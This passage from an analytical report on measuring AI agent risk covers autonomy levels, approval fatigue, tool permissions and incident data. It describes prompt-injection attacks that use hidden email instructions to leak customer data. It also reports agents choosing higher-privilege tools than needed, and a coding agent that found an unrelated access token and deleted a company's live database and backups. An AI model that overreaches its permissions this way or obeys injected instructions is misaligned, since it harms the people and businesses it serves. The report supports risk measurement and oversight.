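| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and feedback while the agent does most of the work | GitHub Copilot's agent |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs approval | Devin, a coding agent |
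| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a design choice, since developers can make even a very capable agent ask before every action. They consider the agent's tools separately. They propose measuring the level by having the agent work alone at first, then gradually adding human help until it succeeds often enough. The less help it needs, the higher its level. An unreliable agent would therefore get a low level, even if its owner lets it run unsupervised.

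Another method is to read the code that runs the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers scored each application as low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions the agent can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its parts interact, how often it consults a person, and how well people can see what it is doing. Seven of the ten got the highest autonomy score for how often they consult a person, which means the agents doing the work never consult the user.

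Reading an agent's code avoids the expense and risk of running it, but the resulting scores can be unreliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the researchers' agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions. Agreement on actions was low partly because developers can add their own tools. Code also can't show whether people read the approval requests they receive.

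Companies can also observe behaviour in their logs, such as how long an agent works between messages from its user and how often the user interrupts it. The logs record real use, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

### One coding agent on all three measures

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows how much results can differ between the measures. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent's original default was to ask for approval before every file change and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Users could turn these prompts off. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Cihon and colleagues scored Claude Code, so this report applied their criteria to produce the first four rows below.

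| Measure | Approval for every change and command | No permission prompts |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | Level 1 to 3, depending on who does the planning | Level 4 |
| Code: actions | High | High |
| Code: environment, on the user's own computer | High | High |
| Code: human involvement | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| Behaviour: share of requested actions that go ahead | 97% | Nearly all |

Even without prompts, the agent doesn't reach level 5, because the user can still interrupt it and answer its questions. It scores high on actions in both settings because a shell command can do almost anything on a computer.

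The 97% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By design, the two settings are at opposite ends of the scale for human involvement, but in practice almost the same share of actions goes ahead under both.

The product's name doesn't show which setting people use. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off, and by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

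### How small risks add up over many steps

The simplest reason to expect more risk from more autonomy is that the agent takes more steps before anyone looks. Suppose each unreviewed step has the same small chance h of doing harm, independently of the others. The chance that one step does no harm is 1 − h, and the chance that T steps all do no harm is (1 − h)ᵀ. Therefore:

**chance of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ**

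If h is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.02% for a run of 20 steps and about 2% for a run of 2,000. When the chance is small, it is close to h × T.

When each step is equally safe, a longer run is more dangerous only because it has more steps. A hundred runs of 20 steps carry the same total risk as one run of 2,000. A company that compares agents by harm per run will therefore find the more autonomous agent riskier, even if it does no more harm for the same amount of work.

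Independence is a strong assumption. If one misunderstanding typically leads to ten harmful steps, the expected number of harmful steps stays the same, but only about 0.2% of the long runs contain any, and those runs are much worse. Early mistakes can also make later ones more likely, as Feng and colleagues warn. In that case, h rises during the run and the formula gives too low a result.

If reviewers stop a share c of harmful steps before they take effect, the hazard rate falls from h to h × (1 − c). An agent's own pauses to ask questions have a less certain effect. If the agent pauses after every 20 steps and the user just tells it to continue, 2,000 steps still carry a 2% risk. Pausing helps if the user notices a mistake, or if the agent stops before its most dangerous steps. For example, if a tenth of the steps carry 90% of the risk, asking before each of them lowers the total risk to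 about 0.2%, provided the user always decides correctly.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two data sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate calls into runs. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but only for one product that people use mainly for programming.

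In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least roughly 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may also have started trusting the agent with larger tasks.

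| Measure | New users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (most complex tasks) |

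Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a shift from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of supervision. In about a third of them, users supplied missing information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input.

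The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These rates don't show that it asked at the right moments.

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8% of calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

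Anthropic also had Claude score the risk and autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, but planting hidden code to steal access keys scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk.

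Many of the riskiest calls were probably safety tests, which Anthropic couldn't separate from real use. Claude made all these classifications, and privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying data. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. Above all, the risk scores are a model's judgement of what could go wrong, and the study didn't measure how often things actually went wrong.

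### Later figures from three companies

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) followed in June and covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns of about ten actions each. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve, so the people who let the agent do the most per prompt also knew the most about the task. The study leaves out use without a person present, where autonomy is highest.

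Heavy use can lead to many incidents even at a modest autonomy level. If h, the chance that a single action does harm, were 0.00001, a session of 40 actions would have a 0.04% chance of doing harm, but 400,000 such sessions would produce about 160 harmful actions on average.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used data from customers of its company, which analyses software teams' data, and found that the longest 0.1% of their Claude Code turns lasted at least 94 minutes. Some of that time was idle. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software tests to finish. Measuring autonomy in minutes would count this waiting as independent work, so the number of steps is a better measure. The paper also reports that 83% of the longest turns had little supervision, but that is partly because a turn ends when the user does something.

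OpenAI's figures for its agent Codex measure how much work people hand over. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users who gave it a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* (Buteau) reports that the top 1% of OpenAI's own staff had their agents working for a total of 71 hours or more in a single day, which is too much work for anyone to check step by step. These figures don't show how much of the work people reviewed in other ways, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's approval rates.

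### Whether people read what they approve

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because a careful user would approve about as many requests if at least 97% of them were harmless. Researchers would have to plant dangerous requests to find out whether people notice them.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve.

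An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The table applies these results to the run of 2,000 steps.

| Illustration: 2,000 steps, h = 0.00001 | Share of harmful steps stopped | Chance of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 2.0% |
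| Tired reviewer | 5% | 1.9% |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Automated check | 89% | 0.2% |

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets customers get more work out of the agent. Even so, approving each step would make a large difference only if people did several times better on their own projects than the testers did.

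People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but unwanted, so this rate doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

### Whether risk rises with autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. They reviewed research, surveys, news and marketing about agents, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy. They concluded that autonomy increases the risks to most of these values, though it can also bring benefits such as efficiency. The argument is reasonable, but the paper contains no incident rates, so it can't show how steeply risk rises with autonomy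 or whether ranking real deployments by autonomy would match their actual risk.

The meaning of "fully autonomous" also varies. Mitchell and colleagues use it for systems that can write and run their own code beyond set limits, which some coding agents may already do. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use it only for AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A ban based on the first definition could therefore cover products that would be allowed under the second.

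Some evidence comes from a test of prompt injection (instructions planted by an attacker) that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models with the automated check | 0% |
| Claude models without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automated review | 5.83% |
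| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

For both companies' models, removing the check let more attacks through, as Mitchell and colleagues would expect. But GPT-5.6 Sol with review was about 65 times as vulnerable as the Claude models without checks. Ranking these deployments by autonomy would have put them in the wrong order, because the choice of model affected vulnerability more than the review setting did. The test covered only one kind of harm, and OpenAI has since updated its review mode.

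Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't show which mode is safer overall, because the systems may flag the two modes at different rates. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

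People may also give more freedom to agents that fail less, which would make hazard rates fall as exposure rises. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't show that working more independently made the agent more successful. A randomised comparison of approval settings could test whether it did.

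### What the level adds to better measurements

Once a company knows how many steps an agent takes, how often they go wrong, how well review works and which mistakes it can undo, it can estimate the lasting harm directly:

**expected lasting harms = steps × hazard rate per step × share that review misses × share that nobody can undo**

In the invented example below, agent A edits a copy of a database and nobody reviews its steps. Agent B edits the live database, and an employee must approve every step but catches only 13.6% of the harmful ones.

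| Illustration: one month | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | Observer | Approves every step |
| Steps | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful steps before review | 10 | 10 |
| Share that review misses | 100% | 86.4% |
| Share that nobody can undo | 1% | 20% |
| Expected lasting harms | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Agent A has the higher autonomy level but does far less lasting harm. Given these figures, the autonomy level adds almost nothing to the estimate. Knowing the level could still help if the hazard rate is uncertain, because an agent that chooses its own plan may do things nobody thought to test.

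The level is more useful before an agent's first run, when there are no logs. A regulator could require closer inspection of any agent that can act without approval, just as it could for one with many users. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates setting the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, tools or environment. Such a limit could guarantee that the agent asks for approval, but people could still approve requests without reading them.

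Reversibility can help a company decide when an agent should ask for approval. If 0.8% of the agent's actions are irreversible and it asks only before those, a run of 2,000 steps needs about 16 approvals instead of 2,000, few enough that people may read them with some care. But the agent or an automated check has to recognise the irreversible actions, and many small reversible mistakes can still take a lot of work to correct. The company should also log the approval setting for each run, since a product with a cautious default may often run with the prompts turned off.

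## Tool permissions as an indicator

A company can list an agent's permissions, like its autonomy level, before the agent first runs. The list is a good guide to risk only if it includes everything the agent can reach and reflects how much damage each permission allows.

### Granted, used and reachable permissions

Three different things can count as an agent's permissions:

- **Granted permissions** are the rights in the agent's settings, such as reading orders or paying refunds.
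- **Used permissions** are the ones that the logs show it exercising.
- **Reachable permissions** also include what the agent could get at indirectly, for example with a password in a file it can read or through another agent that acts on its requests.

Suppose a shop grants its refund agent ten permissions, and the agent uses three of them in a normal month. One of the other seven lets it read a shared folder where an employee once saved the password to the shop's bank account. The agent can then reach all the shop's money, which neither the number of permissions granted nor the number used would show.

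Often, most granted permissions go unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. Unused permissions remain available, and agents seem quite ready to use them. In tests with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a higher-privilege tool in over 30% of cases, although a more limited one would have been enough.

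A list of tools also leaves out most of the ways to limit them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels of control:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool
- what the agent can enter, such as a recipient or an amount
- how much data comes back
- how much authority the agent can pass on to another agent

Two shops may each have one refund tool, but if the first shop's tool can pay at most €50 to the original card and the second's can pay any amount to any account, the second shop could lose far more money.

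Permissions can also combine across agents, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for this at the design stage. If one agent writes summaries of customer records to a shared folder and another emails the folder's contents to suppliers, the two together can leak customer data, though neither could alone.

### Why counting tools misleads

A tool that runs code can do the work of many others. The invented example below compares it with twenty narrow tools.

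| Illustration | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 20 | 1 |
| What the tools do | Each looks up one kind of shop record | Runs any command on an office computer |
| Can change or delete data | No | Yes, anything the computer's user can |
| Can use passwords stored on the computer | No | Yes |
| Can send data out | No | Yes, if the computer is online |

Agent A has twenty tools and agent B has one, but agent B can do far more damage. The count is also easy to change without changing what an agent can do. For example, the shop could combine agent A's twenty lookups into one tool with a menu.

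Even a good weight for each tool misses the risks that come from combining tools. If an agent can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out, a stranger can email it hidden instructions to find the customer list and forward it. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The attack requires private data to steal, outside text to carry the instructions and an outgoing channel to send the data, so removing any one of them prevents this attack.

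Suppose an agent handles 10,000 emails a month, ten of them contain such instructions, and it follows them 20% of the time. The shop can expect two leaks a month if the agent has all three permissions, and none from this attack if it has any two. A score that adds a point for each permission would rise only from two to three when the shop added the last one.

A tool that only reads can supply two of the three. Opening a web page exposes the agent to a stranger's text, and the page's address can carry data out, because the site's owner sees every address the agent requests. Removing the outgoing channel doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. If the agent can still read strangers' emails and delete files, an attacker could try to make it delete the files.

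### What 177,436 public tools can do

The largest study of agents' permissions, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), covers public tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein searched the software site GitHub and a registry called Smithery for these servers, and used two published lists to make sure well-known ones were included. Stein works at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-wrote the study that scored agents' autonomy from their code.

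The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to exclude anything that wasn't a server with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The model then classified the tools by what they do and how general they are. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, work in open environments, while narrow ones connect to a particular service. To check the labels, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers.

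| Classification | Agreement with the model | Kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Broad area of work, by server | 78% | 0.32 |
| General-purpose or narrow | 72% | 0.3 |
| Level of payment autonomy | 83% | 0.42 |

The labels are therefore fairly reliable for action tools but much less so for general-purpose tools. This is unfortunate because how general a tool is greatly affects what an agent can do with it.

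Stein estimated use from downloads and found a large shift towards tools that change things.

| | Share of published tools | Share of use, November 2024 | Share of use, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tools | 36% | 27% | 65% |
| General-purpose tools | 14% | 41% | 50% |

The two increases overlap, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act. Tools for controlling browsers and computers drove much of the growth. Among servers from registered companies, action tools' share of use rose even faster, from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists' projects don't explain the trend.

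Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. In the subset with location data, about half of the downloads came from the United States. Stein found signs of AI coding assistance in 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026.

### Downloads are installations

"Use" in these figures is closer to permissions granted than to permissions used. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and download counts, like other install counts, include copies that nobody uses. One company may download the same server a hundred times a day because it sets up a fresh computer for every test, while another may download it once and run it for a year.

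Stein also counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that edit files and one that reads them, each download adds nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads files. Some of the rise in action tools could therefore come from servers that bundle more of them, with no change in what agents do.

Another weakness, which biases the results in the opposite direction, is that Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for the older servers. A server that could only read files in 2024 and gained editing tools in summer 2025 counts as having had them from the start. This makes the early share of action tools too high and its rise too small.

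The sample leaves out private tools, and the download counts exclude remote servers and the ready-made connections in chatbots. Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's usage counts, which cover some remote servers. Software tools made up 80% of use on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads, so the download figures somewhat overrepresent developers.

### Stakes and the payments trial

To estimate how much is at stake, Stein matched tools to occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. In an O*NET survey, workers report how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Stein counts jobs scoring below 50 out of 100 as low-stakes and those above 75 as high-stakes. Most action tools support medium-stakes jobs, such as managing computer systems. Finance is the main exception, with many more tools than expected for such high-stakes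 work.

An occupation's stakes can be quite different from those of the tools used in it. Stein notes that the tools for doctors process images but don't authorise prescriptions, so a high-stakes job may involve low-stakes tools. Managing computer systems is a medium-stakes job, but a tool for it may be able to delete a company's only copy of its data.

Payments are easier to classify because the tool's description usually shows whether it can move money. In a trial with UK financial authorities, part of the institute's work with the Bank of England, Stein sorted payment servers into four levels:

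1. The agent can only read payment information.
2. It can create a payment request or link.
3. It can pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal.
4. It can pay directly, for example on a blockchain.

The number of servers that can make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period. The ability to make payments therefore seems to have spread about as fast as public tools overall, although one figure counts servers and the other counts tools.

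The trial's main benefit is early notice. A tool for Coinbase wallets appeared on GitHub in January 2025, months before a website announced wallets for agents. Stein also found a trend towards tools for cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse. A regulator could use such signs to decide which companies to interview, but would need usage data to find out how much money the agents move.

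General-purpose tools make this kind of monitoring less informative. An agent that controls a browser can pay at any online shop without a payment tool, so it would not appear among the 1,578 servers. Stein expects tool counts to reveal less about particular industries as such agents spread, and suggests also tracking published "skills", which are instructions for using general tools on specific tasks.

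### Scores that combine permissions with autonomy

Several researchers have tried to combine permissions and autonomy in one score. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a "Degree of Autonomy" framework for banks, with this formula:

**R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T**

I is the worst harm a wrong output could cause, on a scale from 1 to 10 that the business assigns by judgement. A is the autonomy level, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the points for tools, up to a maximum of 20:

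**T = the smaller of 20 and (0.5n₁ + 1n₂ + 2.5n₃ + 5n₄)**

Each of the four counts is the number of tools in one class. The table shows an example, a refund agent with one tool in each class.

| Illustration: the agent's tools | Class | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 1: reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Track a parcel on the delivery company's system | 2: reads from an external service | 1.0 |
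| Save a draft reply | 3: makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Pay a refund | 4: makes irreversible changes | 5.0 |
| Total (T) | | 9.0 |

Suppose the shop rates the impact at 6 and the autonomy level at 4, because nobody reviews routine refunds. Then:

**R = 0.6 × 6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 14.4 + 3.6 = 18.0**

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in tier 1, which has the strictest testing, and those below 15.2 are in tier 3. The refund agent is in tier 2.

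The cap on T prevents a long list of harmless tools from making an agent look dangerous. One agent in the paper has 60 tools that only read internal data, and it scores just 9.2. But four tools that can each make irreversible payments get the same maximum of 20 points as 40 internal lookups. The impact rating is supposed to capture that difference, so the result depends heavily on who assigns the rating.

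The formula has no class for a tool that runs code, and it can't represent the combination of private data, outside text and an outgoing channel. An internal lookup and a web reader add up to only 1.5 points, although together they may be enough to leak customer data.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) rates an agent's tools by the risk level of the most dangerous one instead of adding them up. A single tool that runs code therefore counts in full, and twenty lookup tools count no more than one. The score also includes autonomy, data sensitivity, external connections, persistent memory and weak controls, such as credentials that grant too much access, but the paper doesn't give the weights. AutoGPT scored highest of 13 open-source agents, with 71 out of 100.

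*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action instead of the agent's whole set of permissions. A language model or a person rates the action from 0 to 1 on aspects such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and the score is a weighted average of these ratings. In the paper's example, an agent about to sign up on an unfamiliar website scores 0.58, so it has to confirm the user's identity and email address first. The score reflects what the agent is doing at the time, but if a model interprets an action incorrectly, its risk rating may also be wrong.

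| Scheme | How permissions count | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of Autonomy | Weighted sum of tools, with a cap | A simulation with 17 invented agents |
| AgentRiskBOM | Mainly the most dangerous tool | A comparison with a second scoring formula |
| AURA | Through the risk of each action | One worked example |

None of the three papers compares its scores with later incidents. Dutta and Moharir's two formulas ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same risk label only 46% of the time. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the formulas were consistent, since both could be wrong in the same way.

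AgentRiskBOM may be more useful for detecting changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software detected every one. A company could use this change detection to require a new review whenever an agent's permissions grow, without relying on the score.

### How attack-surface measures have fared

Software engineers have had longer to test a similar idea. A program's attack surface is the set of ways an outsider can get data into or out of it. In *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), Manadhata and Wing measured this by adding up a program's accessible functions, communication channels and stored data. They weighted each one by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed to gain access. A function that runs with an administrator's rights and is open to anyone therefore counts for more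 than one that requires a login.

Manadhata and Wing surveyed system administrators about the method and compared its components with the severity ratings in Microsoft's security bulletins. They also examined security patches for the Firefox browser and the ProFTPD file server, and found that most reduced the measured attack surface. The measure therefore captures something that matters for security. But the patches fixed known weaknesses, so the finding doesn't show that the measure would have predicted those weaknesses.

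*Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen and colleagues, 2015) later compared the attack surface of Windows 8 with the locations of its known vulnerabilities. It used crash reports to approximate the attack surface as the program files that were running when users' computers crashed. These files made up 48% of the total and contained about 95% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, they had about 19 times as many vulnerabilities per file as those that never appeared in a crash report.

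The result supports measuring what software does in practice, since crash reports record which code ran. It may overstate the benefit, because security researchers probably look harder at code that crashes. Vulnerabilities are also an imperfect measure of harm, because attackers never use most of the ones that researchers find. A comparable test for agents would record their permissions now and later check whether those with broader permissions caused more harm per run.

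### A deleted production database

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. PocketOS stored its data with the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder and a Railway employee both published detailed accounts, which agree on most of the facts.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane explains that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token (a kind of password for programs) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had to restore a copy that was three months old, so rental firms had no record of bookings for customers who were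 already at the counter.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. He writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disagrees and lists narrower tokens, including some for a single project, but accepts that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a program can act, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention any that allow changes to web addresses but not deletions. A token for the live project might therefore have allowed the same deletion.

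The table shows what four permission measures would probably have indicated the day before.

| Measure | What it would have shown | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | A few general tools for editing files and running commands | No |
| Permissions granted for the task | Changes to a test environment | No |
| Permissions used | A token used to manage web addresses | No |
| Reachable permissions | A token that could delete live data and its backups | Yes |

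The Degree of Autonomy score also depends on which permissions a company counts. If PocketOS had considered only the test environment, it might have rated the impact at 3 and the autonomy level at 4, with 2.5 points for reversible changes. The score would have been 8.2, well inside the lowest tier. Including the token would have raised the impact to 10 and added 5 points for an irreversible action, for a score of 27.0, just below the highest tier. These ratings are illustrative, but no plausible change to the weights would correct the score of a company that leaves the token off its list.

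The danger had also been described publicly. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, another customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, while deletions on the website could be undone for 48 hours. Someone who had found the token and read the documentation could have known what the agent was able to do.

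This is only one case, chosen because something went wrong. Many programmers' computers probably hold similar tokens that no agent has ever misused, so a search for reachable permissions would raise many false alarms. These matter less here than they would for an inspector choosing whom to visit, because replacing a broad token with a narrower one usually takes little effort. The search should come before the agent starts work, since nobody can step in within nine seconds.

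Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that PocketOS got its data back. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface, so a customer who notices a deletion in time now loses much less. All four measures would still give the same results, because the same token would still let an agent delete the same volume.

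## Whether exposure has tracked harm from AI so far

A search for reachable permissions would have found the token that PocketOS's agent used, but one known failure can't show how well an indicator works in general. Three studies offer broader evidence by comparing harm from AI with AI use over time. They cover driverless cars, chatbots and advanced AI as a whole, so none tests the indicators on agents alone.

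### Vehicle incidents and mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues checked how well news reports show changes in harm over time by comparing the 75 automated vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with official records from California. Companies testing these vehicles in the state must report every collision within ten days and their mileage once a year.

The monthly number of incidents in the database hardly moved with the number of collision reports the state received, with a correlation of only 0.12. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 reports. Slow news reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months raised it to 0.20 at best, which could be due to chance.

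Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into six phases, from no recorded incidents, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.062, barely better than chance. The version they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same figure.

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months compared, because the database had no incidents in those months, while California received at least one report every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. The paper's date range, January 2019 to February 2025, also covers 74 months, not 85. The exact kappa is therefore less reliable than the general finding that the two records disagree.

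Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database stayed about the same, while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues infer that the cars weren't getting more dangerous and that growth in driving kept the count from falling. They may be right, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

They also argue that a panel of experts could learn more from the database than statistics would show. They report their own expert reading rather than a separate panel's. They set aside Tesla's cars, which a person supervises, and looked for incidents that marked a change in which companies were operating in California. They found three: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and the crash that led to Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This reading recovered some turning points that the statistics had missed,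 but people who already know an industry's history can easily see that history in the data.

The reading also depends on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that incidents mostly follow miles driven. This is close to what someone arguing for exposure as an indicator has to prove, so the result can't count as evidence for it. The study does show that news-based incident counts measure harm poorly, even for driverless cars, which reporters follow closely. Anyone who checked exposure against such counts could reject a good indicator or accept a bad one.

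No mandatory reports exist for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of stars programmers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub. Their data covered 296 incidents. After adjusting for exposure and media attention, they found a lasting rise in incidents that began in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. However, stars measure interest in a tool more than its use, and no independent record exists to confirm the earlier date.

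### The chatbot case step by step

Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure and harm separately. For each case, they first specified who was at risk, what exposed them, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then used the trends in exposure and harm to place the case in one of four categories, or in none if the evidence was too weak.

| | Harm per use rises | Harm per use falls |
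|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

For chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, the calculation had four steps:

1. They took the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. Using ChatGPT's share of web traffic and of US users, they estimated that the number of Americans using any chatbot each week grew from 34 million to 243 million.
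3. They applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users have a conversation with signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.
4. They multiplied these conversations by the share of bad replies, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Relevant conversations grew faster than harmful ones, so the case counts as mitigating. Mengesha and colleagues gave this reading a weight of about 59%, with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. These weights allow for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, but those error sizes were rough guesses.

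The result can't show that exposure predicts harm, because step 4 calculates harm from exposure. Doubling the estimated number of users would double the estimates of both exposure and harm. The informative figure is OpenAI's share of bad replies.

Yearly totals also hide a rise and then a fall in harm. On the same figures, Americans had about 133,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 and about 126,000 in December 2025. The number of relevant conversations grew sevenfold over those two years, but OpenAI's improvements offset that growth. A forecast of harm based on exposure would have been far too high for the end of 2025, but not for the first half of that year, when use was growing and the share of bad replies had not yet fallen.

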